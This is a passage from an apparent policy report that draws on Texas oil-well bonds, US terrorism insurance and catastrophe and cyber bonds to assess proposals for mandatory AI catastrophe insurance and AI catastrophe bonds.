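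Pollution fell too. Departing producers abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Water protection violations per lease fell by about a quarter. The improvement came from small producers, while large ones showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Well blowouts fell by 69%, or 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The evidence is weaker for pollution than for departures because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law, and other changes could have contributed. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules from 2001 and 2002 and found none that seemed likely to have had such effects.

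### Why Texas did not need a public fund

Small producers in Texas complained, as filling stations had, that they could not get cover. But insurers had sold these bonds for a decade under the partial mandate, the amounts were small, and insurers could demand collateral. Until 2004, the law also let producers pay the state 12.5% of the required amount each year instead of buying a bond. This was expensive for safe producers, so it did not take the best customers away from insurers as the tank funds had. From 2002 to 2005, 97% of producers with bonds got them from an insurer or a bank rather than depositing their own money.

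A temporary fee of this kind could support an AI insurance mandate in its first years. The fee would have to be higher than what a safe developer would pay for private cover, and it would have to end on a fixed date. Regulators would also need to know roughly what private cover should cost, which regulators in Texas could learn from an existing market.

The departures are a reason for caution about Reti and Weil's forecast, which depends on more companies joining the market. A mandate raises demand from companies that stay, but it can drive out small ones that might have bought cover later. In Texas these exits were mostly beneficial, because the producers that left had worse records. But small AI developers are not necessarily more dangerous than large ones. The companies best able to pay for cover also train the most capable models, so a mandate that pushed business towards them could leave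 the risk of a catastrophe unchanged or raise it.

The Texas bonds also left most of the cost uncovered. In 2015 they paid for only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). By 2021 Texas expected to spend $303 million on 6,000 abandoned wells, or about $50,000 each. A $25,000 bond, which may cover ten wells, would pay for half the cost of cleaning up a single well.

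With bonds this small, a large company can still gain by selling an old well to a small one that may never plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that went to small companies were especially likely to stay unplugged. An AI developer could similarly move a risky model into a separate company with few assets. To prevent this, a mandate would have to base the required cover on the harm the model could do, regardless of the owner's size.

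## Terrorism insurance after September 2001

The law requires nuclear operators, tanker owners and fuel tank owners to hold cover. Congress has instead required insurers to offer terrorism cover since 2002, and customers may decline it. The share of business policies that included it rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% in 2006. But this growth restored cover that most businesses had before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government had promised to pay much of the cost of another very large attack.

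### How the cover disappeared

Before the September 2001 attacks, a standard commercial policy covered terrorism (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026). Insurers generally saw no need to exclude it, much as most did not mention AI in their policies until recently.

The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Reinsurers then excluded terrorism as their contracts came up for renewal, many on January 1, 2002. Without reinsurance, insurers would have had to bear all of another such loss, so they began to exclude terrorism too. They could not exclude it from workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees injured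 at work, because state law requires that coverage.

Congress feared that the shortage would delay construction and property sales and raise rents. It passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, initially for three years.

### What insurers must offer

An insurer must offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from those for other losses. If a policy covers $50 million of fire damage to an office building, the insurer must also offer $50 million of cover against terrorism. The insurer must disclose the price, but the Act does not limit it. A customer who declines the offer can still negotiate narrower cover.

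Insurers can avoid risks they dislike by quoting a high price, turning a customer away or ending sales of a type of insurance. They can also exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks if the policy excludes that kind of damage from any cause.

The duty therefore helps only customers whom an insurer is already willing to insure. A similar duty for AI could restore AI cover to ordinary companies whose policies now exclude it, but it would not require any insurer to sell a frontier developer a billion-dollar liability policy.

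### Who pays after an attack

The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.

Suppose an attack costs the industry $10 billion, of which one insurer owes $1 billion. If that insurer earned $2 billion in eligible premiums the year before, its deductible is $400 million. It also pays 20% of the remaining $600 million, which brings its share to $520 million. The government pays the remaining $480 million.

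The Treasury must later recover 140% of that $480 million, or $672 million, through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so a surcharge of about 0.2% for one year would raise the money. Recovery becomes partly or wholly optional once the industry's own payments for attacks pass $58.7 billion, the threshold for 2026.

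The Act also limits the total that insurers and the government must pay for insured losses to $100 billion a year. If attacks caused $150 billion of insured losses in one year, policyholders would bear the last $50 billion. The cap protects insurers much as the nuclear liability cap protects plant operators.

The formula is generous to captives. A captive with $10 million of eligible premiums has a deductible of only $2 million. If its owner suffered a $500 million loss, the government would pay about $398 million. For a 2026 exercise, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The government would have paid 48% of the captives' losses, compared with 26% for larger US insurers. If frontier developers insured themselves through captives, an AI backstop that copied this formula could pass most of a catastrophe's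 losses to taxpayers for very little premium.

### How many customers bought the cover

The take-up rate, the share of potential buyers who buy the cover, depends heavily on how one measures it. Counting policies gives the most weight to small businesses, while adding up policy limits gives the most weight to large ones. The figures here come from the Federal Insurance Office and leave out workers' compensation, where take-up is 100% by law. The recent ones also leave out captives.

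| Year | By number of policies | By premium | By property limits | By liability limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 27% | – | – | – |
| 2006 | about 60% | – | – | – |
| 2018 | about 80% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| 2024 | 79% | 58% | 51% | 59% |
| 2025 | 76% | 56% | 41% | 77% |

The first two figures come from earlier Treasury studies and the rest from compulsory data returns, so the rise between 2006 and 2018 may partly reflect the change in method. The increase from 27% to 60% is too large to explain that way.

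Since 2018 the covered share of property limits has fallen by almost half. Large property owners may be declining the cover more often, or, as a Treasury advisory committee has suggested, customers may be moving the risk between types of insurer. For example, a company that moved its terrorism cover to its own captive insurer would drop out of these figures while still having cover. The jump in liability take-up from 59% to 77% in one year also suggests that the measures based on limits are noisy.

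### Prices

The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury that since the programme began, prices for terrorism cover on property have fallen by about 80% and take-up has risen by about 130%. A 130% increase from 27% would bring take-up to 62%, which fits the other evidence. Aon makes money selling insurance and wants Congress to keep the programme, but it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the fall in prices.

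Prices have changed little in recent years. From 2019 to 2025, insurers that charged for terrorism cover within a wider policy charged 2.3–3.0% of the policy's premium on average. Insurers included about 31% of terrorism cover within wider policies, measured by premium, at no extra charge.

In 2025 terrorism insurance cost an average of $27 per $1 million of cover as part of a wider policy and $554 as a separate policy, probably because buyers of separate policies face more risk. At these prices, $1 billion of cover would cost $27,000 or $554,000 a year, compared with the $100–140 million that Reti and Weil expect for AI bonds. Terrorism insurers can charge so little partly because the government would bear much of the loss from the worst attacks.

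### Why take-up rose

The Act applied to the whole country at once, so no unaffected state can serve as a comparison the way Illinois did for Michigan's fuel tanks. The timing still helps separate the possible causes.

Insurers had to offer terrorism cover throughout 2003, but most customers at first declined it, leaving nearly three-quarters of policies without it. The federal backstop was also in place from the start, and it became less generous as take-up rose. Congress added a minimum industry loss of $50 million for 2006, below which the government would pay nothing, and doubled it for 2007. Neither the duty to offer nor the backstop can explain the rise in take-up by itself, although insurers would probably not have cut prices so far without the backstop.

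Falling prices better explain why customers changed their minds. Regional differences in 2025 also suggest that buyers care about price. Take-up of terrorism cover in property insurance, measured by premium, was 80% in Maine and 68% in New York, but only 41% in Louisiana and 29% in Florida. Fear of terrorism can hardly explain that order. Insurers often quote terrorism cover as a percentage of the whole premium, so an owner who pays a lot for hurricane cover also pays more for terrorism cover, and may have less money left for optional extras.

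Take-up overstates demand because some of the cover is free. If 31% of the cover outside workers' compensation is also free, customers who paid for it account for about 39% of premiums rather than 56%.

Lenders probably contributed to the take-up of terrorism insurance. Property developers need terrorism cover to get construction loans, according to an insurance trade association that Hemenway quotes in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). If lenders matter, take-up should be higher for property insurance than for liability insurance, because the building secures the loan. Take-up measured by premium was higher for property insurance in all but a handful of states in 2025, but the national figures measured by limits were higher for liability insurance, so this is weak evidence. Lenders to AI developers might also ask for catastrophe cover,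 though a small bond would give them little protection.

The absence of large losses made it easier for insurers to cut prices. No attack has triggered the programme, and insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 without paying any of it out for a certified attack. But a long quiet period can make customers less worried. Take-up, measured by premium, has slipped since 2018 even though the price has hardly changed. Places of worship, which have more reason to worry than most, had a take-up rate of about 72% in 2025, even though terrorism cover made up a larger share of their premiums.

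Take-up of terrorism insurance more than doubled in three years without a duty to buy, which could give Reti and Weil some encouragement. But terrorism insurers already had the customers, the policies and decades of experience with property damage, and they only had to restore cover they had recently removed. AI catastrophe insurers would start with almost none of these advantages.

### The lapse in January 2015

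The programme expired on December 31, 2014, and President Obama signed its renewal on January 12, 2015. The Federal Insurance Office links fluctuations in the market to lapses in the programme and doubts about its renewal. When Congress has left renewal until late, some insurers have written "springing exclusions" into policies, according to a coalition of business policyholders. These clauses cancel the terrorism cover if the Act expires.

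Springing exclusions, which remove terrorism cover if the federal backstop expires, are good evidence that some insurers would not sell the cover on the same terms without the backstop. The lapse in January 2015 is much weaker evidence of what insurers would do if the backstop ended permanently. It lasted less than two weeks, and insurers had reason to expect Congress to act, so they could wait. After a permanent end, they would have to either leave the market or charge more.

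### Whether the backstop crowds out private capital

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise. A reinsurer covering the same losses would have to charge a premium, so it could not compete, just as private insurers could not compete with the state funds for fuel tanks. The surcharges after an attack do not solve this problem, because commercial policyholders across the country share them. An insurer with many customers in Manhattan pays no more for its federal protection than one that collects the same premiums from farms in Iowa.

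The early figures fit this argument. Treasury studies put private reinsurance capacity for terrorism at $4–6 billion in 2005 and $6–8 billion in 2006, and it was still $6–8 billion in 2014. A 2015 law moved more of the risk to the private sector in stages, for instance by raising the minimum industry loss that triggers federal payments from $100 million to $200 million by 2020. The Federal Insurance Office has seen no market disruption from these changes, which suggests that the government had been carrying some risk that private companies could bear.

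A small market also operates without federal support. In 2025 customers paid insurers $212 million for 3,865 policies that cover only terrorism and do not qualify for government payments. The average policy cost about $55,000, compared with $45,000 for those with federal support, though the coverage limits may differ.

Defenders of the programme reply that private companies could never replace it. The Reinsurance Association of America told the Treasury that the capacity its members now supply is "contingent on the continued presence" of the programme. Insurers also argue that terrorists adapt to defences and that governments keep data on attempted attacks secret, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. These companies benefit from free protection, so their opinion alone should not count for much.

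The government does not pay an insurer's deductible or its 20% share of losses above that, so reinsurers can sell cover for both without competing against free government cover. They supply far less of it for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks than for conventional ones. The size of the possible loss can explain this difference, but crowding out by the government cannot easily do so. The worst case in one model was a loss of $625 billion, more than three-quarters of the roughly $805 billion of capital that the world's reinsurers had in 2025.

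The shortage in 2002 also supports the defenders, because no federal programme existed to crowd out private insurers. But insurers had just suffered an enormous loss, and the market had little time to recover before Congress intervened.

The backstop probably displaces some private capital for conventional attacks but very little for the worst ones. A government that wanted to back AI insurance could displace less private capital by charging for its backstop in advance.

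### Private capacity and the renewal of the Act

Private companies now carry much more of the risk. In 2023, insurers other than captives had bought $76.6 billion of reinsurance against a single terrorism loss, and captives had bought another $41.7 billion. Both totals have since stayed fairly steady. The 2014 figure of $6–8 billion was an estimate of what reinsurers were willing to supply, while the newer figures add up every insurer's purchases, even though no single attack would hit every insurer. The figures are therefore not comparable, and the true growth is probably much less than tenfold.

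Many reinsurers include conventional terrorism in contracts that mainly cover natural disasters, so insurers got some of their terrorism reinsurance through contracts they were buying anyway. Investors have supplied little capacity through terrorism bonds, which remain few and small.

Insurers also keep a large share of the risk themselves. Based on 2025 premiums, their deductibles would total about $65 billion if an attack somehow affected all of them. This total grows with premiums because the Act sets deductibles as a percentage of them. Private nuclear cover, by contrast, fell behind inflation. To make private cover grow, an AI law could tie the required amount to something that grows, such as developers' revenue.

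Even so, the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* that the market appears strong with the federal backstop in place. Nobody has tested how much private capacity would remain without it.

The programme was due to expire at the end of 2027, and by 2026 insurers were negotiating policies that ran past that date. The House passed one renewal bill in June 2026 and the Senate passed another on September 28. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the two bills differed on key thresholds. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the House passed the Senate's bill on December 8 and sent it to President Trump to sign. The bill extends the programme to 2034. It changed only the expiry date when senators introduced it in April,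 so the deductible and the government's share will probably stay the same. If Trump signs it, the programme, which Congress originally created for three years, will last for at least 32 years.

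## How investors came to trust hurricane and earthquake bonds

Catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes show how long investors can take to accept an unfamiliar risk. Insurers sold the first ones in the mid-1990s. The market passed $3 billion about seven years later and $5 billion after about ten, and by late November 2026 it had reached $67.6 billion. Investors learned to trust the bonds, but insurers already had a pressing need for the cover, and the laws and lenders that created that need probably contributed as much to the market's growth as trust did.

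### The shortage after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion, far more than most of them had thought one storm could. Eleven insurers failed. In January 1994 the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles cost the industry more than $12 billion. Reinsurers raised their prices and covered less, so insurers looked for money elsewhere. Investors had enough to absorb losses of this size, since the US stock market in the 1990s could gain or lose $15 billion in an ordinary day.

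Artemis starts its count of catastrophe bonds with Georgetown Re, from late 1996. GARP (2023), an association of risk managers, reports that John Seo of the fund manager Fermat Capital considers a 1997 bond from USAA, which insures military families, to be the first. USAA placed its bond privately. Sponsors turned to a wider group of investors once the market was, in Seo's words, "seeded and educated".

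The riskier notes in the USAA deal paid almost 5.8 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate and had an expected loss of about 0.6% a year. Their risk multiple, which the industry usually defines as that spread divided by the expected loss, was roughly nine.

Ordinary reinsurers could still take business from catastrophe bonds. In 1996 the California Earthquake Authority, a publicly run insurer, planned to raise more than $1 billion from bond investors, but Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway sold it reinsurance instead. AI catastrophe bonds could lose their largest customers the same way if one big insurer were willing to cover the risk.

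### Ten years to $5 billion

| Date | Bonds outstanding ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| End of 1996 | less than 0.2 |
| End of 2001 | about 2.5 |
| End of 2006 | about 8.5 |
| End of 2011 | about 13 |
| End of 2016 | 26 |
| End of 2021 | about 36 |
| End of 2025 | 61.3 |
| Late November 2026 | 67.6 |

Figures marked "about" are rounded estimates, and the early ones leave out some private deals. Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts growth from 2016 to the end of 2025 at 134%, or about 10% a year, and the 2016 figure is calculated from that growth.

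The total passed $3 billion in about 2003 and $5 billion in late 2005 or 2006. Because $3 billion in 2003 would be worth more than $5 billion today, the market reached the top of Reti and Weil's $3–5 billion range in about seven years after adjusting for inflation. Their timeline of "within years" is therefore conceivable, but the early hurricane bonds had dozens of potential sponsors and an established reinsurance market to draw customers from.

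A bond market shrinks unless new sales replace the bonds that mature. In 2025 sponsors issued a record $25.6 billion of catastrophe bonds, of which $13.7 billion replaced matured ones. If AI bonds lasted three years, a $3 billion market would need about $1 billion of new sales a year to stay the same size.

### Models, documents and specialist funds

Hurricane Andrew also established the reputation of catastrophe models. Within hours of landfall, the modelling firm AIR estimated that the storm could cost insurers more than $13 billion, and many underwriters dismissed the estimate as far too high.

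A hurricane model simulates thousands of possible years of storms from the historical record, which begins in 1851, and the physics of how storms grow and weaken. For each storm, it estimates the wind at every insured building, the damage, and what the insurer would owe. Suppose a bond covers an insurer's losses between $1 billion and $1.2 billion, and the model simulates 10,000 years. Losses stay below $1 billion in 9,850 of those years, use up half the bond in 50, and use up all of it in 100.

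Expected loss = (50 × 0.5 + 100 × 1) / 10,000 = 1.25% a year

*An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds* (2009) explains that the sponsor typically hires an outside firm to model the risk. Because the sponsor pays the firm, investors have some reason to suspect bias. But the large funds license models and calculate the risk themselves, and a firm that underestimated losses to please sponsors would soon have a record of storms that cost more than it predicted.

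The paperwork also became more familiar. Sponsors sell most of the bonds under Rule 144A, an American rule that lets large institutions trade securities that lack full public registration. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby, in Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), says that the documents and the market's language have become simpler. His firm earns fees from these deals, but the number of new sponsors supports his claim. Fifteen sponsors issued their first bond in 2025, and nine more did so in the second quarter of 2026.

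Investors can also sell before a bond matures, because dealers buy and sell existing bonds. When Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, a leading index of catastrophe bond prices fell by about 10% within days, long before insurers had settled their claims. Investors who thought prices had fallen too far could buy, and the index later recovered much of the loss.

Specialist funds made it worthwhile to study the risk. A pension fund with $20 million to invest will not hire meteorologists, but a manager with billions can. Such a manager can also spread the money across many bonds. A fund with equal amounts in fifty bonds loses 2% if one of them fails completely, which the income from the others should easily cover. However, investors want a steady flow of similar deals before they study a risk, as GARP reports of cyber bonds. Five AI developers each issuing one bond every three years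 would offer fewer than two deals a year.

### Hurricane Katrina and the first total loss

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and cost private insurers about $40 billion. Kamp Re, a $190 million bond that protected Zurich Insurance against American hurricanes and earthquakes, was only weeks old. Its indemnity trigger was based on Zurich's own losses, which passed the threshold. Kamp Re is usually described as the first catastrophe bond to become a total loss.

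The Kamp Re loss was about 4% of the market at the time, and a fund with 2% of its money in the bond could absorb it in a few months. It also settled doubts about whether investors would pay a claim or fight it. Sales of the bonds rose from about $2 billion in 2005 to $4.7 billion in 2006 and $7 billion in 2007.

Katrina had also drained reinsurers' capital, so insurers needed cover from somewhere else and accepted higher prices for it. The boom therefore can't be credited to the payout alone. Flooding in New Orleans had cost far more than modelled, and in 2006 the modelling firm RMS raised its estimates of average annual hurricane losses by about 40% for Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast. Investors seem to have accepted this large correction because they could see what had gone wrong and charge for it.

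Later disasters tested other triggers. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a $300 million parametric bond called Muteki paid out in full. Jamaica's $150 million bond paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl in 2024 because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough. It then paid out in full for Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Jamaica returned to investors in May 2026 and raised $200 million.

Parametric bonds are still rare. According to Artemis, they made up just over 3% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, while 81% had indemnity triggers, which pay out based on the insurer's own claims. Investors' willingness to rely on those claims is a sign of trust, but it has also caused them problems. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, lawsuits in Florida kept pushing up the estimated losses for years, and sponsors held on to collateral that investors had expected back.

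### Lehman Brothers and the missing collateral

In September 2008 four bonds got into trouble, without any natural disaster, because they depended on the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had just gone bankrupt. The bonds were Ajax Re, Carillon, Newton Re and Willow Re.

In many bonds of the period, the trust account held assets that paid more than Treasury bills, and a bank promised to make up any fall in their value through a contract called a total return swap. Investors had thought of this collateral as safe. Suppose, though, that a trust held $100 million of mortgage-related securities and their value fell to $70 million. The bank would owe the trust $30 million. If the bank had failed, the sponsor would have only $70 million of protection, and investors could lose $30 million even without a hurricane.

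*An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, published a few months after the bankruptcy, calls the reach for higher yield a "Trojan horse" that brought credit risk into the market. Investors in at least two of the four bonds, Willow Re and Ajax Re, did not get all their money back. Sponsors sold no new bonds for the rest of 2008, and the market shrank from about $14 billion to $12 billion over the year.

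New deals in 2009 dropped the swaps. Trustees now mostly keep the money in funds that hold US Treasury bills or in notes issued by development banks such as the World Bank, and the contracts limit what else they may buy. The problem was quick to fix because it lay in the collateral and required no new knowledge about hurricanes. An AI bond could start with the safer structure. Its contract would also need to keep technology companies' debt out of the trust account, since an AI catastrophe could reduce the value of that debt just when victims needed the money.

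### How prices rise after losses

The price of the same kind of risk has varied widely in recent years. The quarterly multiples below come from Artemis' market reports and, for 2023, from its *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises*. The last column applies each multiple to Reti and Weil's starting figures of $50 million a year in premiums and a 2% expected loss.

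| Quarter | Average multiple of new bonds | Cover that $50 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 2.05 | $1.22 billion |
| Q1 2023 | 5.52 | $450 million |
| Q3 2023 | 6.87 | $360 million |
| Q4 2023 | 3.68 | $680 million |
| Q4 2024 | 2.78 | $900 million |
| Q4 2025 | 2.44 | $1.02 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 2.29 | $1.09 billion |

Prices began to climb after several years of losses. The average multiple for 2022 was the highest since 2012, according to Artemis, and Hurricane Ian gave investors another reason to ask for higher spreads late that year. Spreads reached a record in 2023, although the average expected loss of new bonds had not risen, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond spreads hit all-time-high in 2023* (2023).

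The change was probably smaller than the peak of 6.87 suggests, because sponsors issue few bonds in the third quarter and a handful of unusual ones can distort the average. The average for the second quarter, the busiest of the year, is steadier. It was 2.23 in 2021, 4.82 in 2023, 3.14 in 2025 and 2.29 in 2026.

Multiples also depend on how risky the bonds are. Bodoff and Gan (2021) call the multiple neither accurate nor particularly useful as a pricing model, because it falls as the expected loss rises. Suppose investors want 3% a year for any bond plus 1.5 times its expected loss. A bond with an expected loss of 0.5% then pays 3.75%, a multiple of 7.5, while one with an expected loss of 6% pays 12%, a multiple of 2. The riskiest notes of spring 2026, part of a bond called Hestia Re, paid 26% for an expected loss of 13.09%, also a multiple of about 2.

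The USAA bond of 1997 had a multiple of nine partly because its expected loss was low. Many bonds with an expected loss below 1% still had multiples above ten in 2023, and some did even in 2026. The drop from nine in 1997 to 2.29 today therefore greatly overstates how much investors' confidence grew.

### Learning about the risk, or plentiful money

The prices investors charged doubled between 2021 and 2023 while the modelled risk stayed the same. Investors had less money to invest after the losses, and rising interest rates gave them safer ways to earn a return. Artemis' *Elevated multiples and spreads persist in cat bond market* attributes the wider spreads to a mismatch between supply and demand. The increase suggests that the earlier yearly fall in prices was not due to investors understanding hurricanes better, since they would still have had that understanding in 2023.

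The fall in spreads since then also seems to reflect plentiful capital more than new knowledge. Adderley describes "a lot of investor capital out there waiting to be deployed". In the second quarter of 2026, 60 of the 70 groups of notes with full price data paid less than the midpoint of the range the sponsor had first suggested. *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026* (Willard, 2026) reports that the Atlantic hurricane season was the quietest since 1983. One quiet season hardly changes a model built on 170 years of storms, but it leaves investors with their principal intact and more income to reinvest. By November the risk spread had reached its lowest level since 2017, according to *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Artemis, 2026).

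Learning mattered more at the start. Without a model they believed, investors would have had no agreed expected loss to multiply into a price, and without Kamp Re and the repairs after Lehman, pension funds might have stayed away. But once investors are willing to buy, prices seem to depend mainly on how much money they have available.

Bond sales grew at both high and low prices. Sponsors issued about $10.5 billion of bonds in 2022 and $16.4 billion in 2023, the year prices peaked. They bought this protection because ordinary reinsurance had also become expensive and because they had more to insure. Home rebuilding costs in the United States rose by 63.7% between 2014 and 2024, according to the data firm Verisk in Artemis' report. Low prices then helped sales reach $25.6 billion in 2025. This counts against the idea that investor confidence could expand AI cover by itself, because the hurricane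 market's growth also depended on insurers needing the protection.

### Demand that rules created

Much of that need comes from mortgage requirements. American lenders require borrowers to insure their homes, usually against wind damage as well as fire, so a family on the Florida coast cannot simply drop its policy when the price doubles. Federal law also requires flood insurance for homes in high-risk areas if the mortgage has federal backing. The government's flood insurance programme sells much of this cover and has sponsored catastrophe bonds since 2018.

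California requires home insurers to offer earthquake cover, but lenders rarely insist on it, and little more than a tenth of the state's insured homeowners buy it. High deductibles and prices partly explain the low take-up, so it can't all be attributed to lenders. Terrorism insurance followed a similar pattern at first, when insurers had to offer it but most customers did not buy it.

Since 2016 European regulators have also required insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that could lose $800 million in such a year and has only $500 million must cover the other $300 million by selling shares, buying reinsurance or sponsoring a bond. American regulators and rating agencies run similar tests. These rules create demand for catastrophe cover in general, and insurers meet some of it with bonds when the price is competitive.

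Insurers that states created for properties nobody else would cover are now among the largest sponsors. In the second quarter of 2026 they issued about $2.1 billion, or 18% of the total:

| Sponsor | Risk | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Windstorm Insurance Association | Several perils in Texas | $750 million |
| Florida Citizens | Florida storms | $600 million |
| California Earthquake Authority | California earthquakes | $425 million |
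| Louisiana Citizens | Louisiana storms | $150 million |
| Massachusetts Property Insurance Underwriting Association | Several perils in Massachusetts | $150 million |

Texas law requires the state's windstorm insurer to arrange a minimum amount of funding, calculated from modelled losses. An AI law could not easily copy that formula without a model of AI losses. According to Artemis, the California FAIR Plan's wildfire bond grew from $250 million to $750 million because investors wanted more.

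State-backed insurers can also attach safety conditions to their bonds. In February 2025, a state-backed insurer in North Carolina sold a $600 million bond that rewards work to protect buildings before a storm. It was the first bond to do this, after several failed attempts (GARP, 2025). Catastrophe bonds took almost thirty years to reach this point, which suggests that it may be hard to make AI bonds reward safety from the beginning, as Reti and Weil want.

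### Data centres want the same investors' money

AI companies may soon bring the catastrophe bond market a lot of business, mostly to insure their buildings. Developers want $10 billion of cover for projects worth about $30 billion, excluding the AI chips, but the construction insurance market can usually supply only $4–4.5 billion, according to Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026). Seven policies of $10 billion each would exceed the size of the entire catastrophe bond market.

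Much of the demand again comes from lenders. Gianfranco Lot of the reinsurer Swiss Re said in September 2026 that the financiers of data centres want more cover than the industry can provide (Artemis, *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective*, 2026). Insurers are exploring bonds that would provide up to $1 billion for one data centre or a group of them, according to ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026).

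Investors have moved more slowly than the announcements suggest. One fund manager discussed data centre deals for January 2026 but declined them over concerns about modelling and valuing the contents. Chips and other contents make up 50–75% of a data centre's value, and the chips may last only one to three years. Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026) reported in March that a first bond could appear within two years, probably with a parametric trigger that might use the site's own sensors. In September Lot said he had not yet seen many vehicles of this kind. A new type of property can therefore slow investors down even when the risks are fires, floods and storms, which they have modelled for decades.

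Specialist investors may prefer data centre risks to AI liability. The fund manager Euler plans to raise about $1 billion to share insurers' data centre risks, with expected returns above 15%, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026). An AI catastrophe bond at Reti and Weil's price would return roughly 12–16% a year on average, counting 4% interest on the collateral and subtracting their 2% expected loss. A specialist fund could therefore hope to earn about as much from storms and fires at data centres as from a risk that nobody has modelled. Euler's figure is a sales target and may prove optimistic, but an AI bond would have to compete with it for the same managers' attention.

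Capital is not the main constraint for now. Leading figures in the market said in a webinar held by the rating agency AM Best that investors could absorb data centre risks but remained concerned about prices and about too much value in one place (Willard, 2026, *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*). If data centre deals multiply, they could use up some of the spare capital that has made catastrophe bonds so cheap to issue in 2026, and AI liability bonds would then have to pay investors more.

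## Bonds for cyberattacks, pandemics and other newer risks

Sponsors have also sold catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks, pandemics, terrorism and a bank's own mistakes. Investors bought every kind, but most never grew into a market. The cyber bond market did best, reaching $1.2 billion in about three years, but it shrank in 2026 when ordinary reinsurance became much cheaper.

### The first cyber bonds

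Cyber insurance covers losses from hacks and computer failures, including lost business and third-party claims. Global premiums grew from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $15 billion in 2023, according to the Geneva Association report *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024). Insurers pass about half of those premiums on to reinsurers, far more than in other types of insurance, because one attack could hit many customers at once. This gave insurers a strong reason to look for more capital.

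In January 2023 the London insurer Beazley privately sold a $45 million bond that would pay if a single cyber event cost it more than $300 million. Two more private deals brought its total for the year to $81.5 million, according to InsurTech Insights' *Beazley Successfully Wraps Up Debut 144A Cyber Catastrophe Bond Closure*, although Pain puts it at $71.5 million. In November the insurer AXIS sold the first widely marketed cyber bond, under the same Rule 144A that most hurricane bonds use. Seven more have followed:

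| Date | Sponsor | Size ($ million) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AXIS | 75 | Own losses from one event |
| December 2023 | Chubb | 150 | Own losses from one event |
| December 2023 | Beazley | 140 | Own losses from one event |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | 50 | Industry losses from one event |
| May 2024 | Beazley | 160 | Own losses from one event |
| September 2024 | Beazley | 210 | Own losses from one event |
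| December 2025 | Beazley | 300 | Own losses from one event |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | 150 | Own losses added up over a period |

These bonds total $1.235 billion, the same figure that Artemis reports from AM Best for the end of 2025. Beazley accounts for two-thirds of the total. The four bonds from 2023 had two-year terms, so $415 million matured around the start of 2026. That left about $820 million, or 1.2% of the catastrophe bond market.

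### What two of the bonds cover

The next table compares the AXIS bond with Beazley's December 2025 bond, which had three classes of notes. The figures come from Artemis' *Long Walk Reinsurance Ltd. (Series 2024-1)* and *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*.

| | AXIS | Beazley Class A | Beazley Class B | Beazley Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $75 million | $140 million | $100 million | $60 million |
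| Starts to pay when one event costs the sponsor | $510 million | $1 billion | $600 million | $500 million |
| Pays in full at | $650 million | $1.4 billion | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Expected loss per year | 1.97% | 0.82% | 1.31% | 2.05% |
| Spread per year | 9.75% | 7% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Multiple | 4.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

If one attack cost Beazley $1.2 billion, Classes B and C would pay in full. Class A would pay half, because $1.2 billion is halfway between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. Beazley would receive $230 million, and other reinsurance or its own capital would have to cover the rest. Investors receive about $25 million a year from Beazley for this protection, on top of the interest on the collateral.

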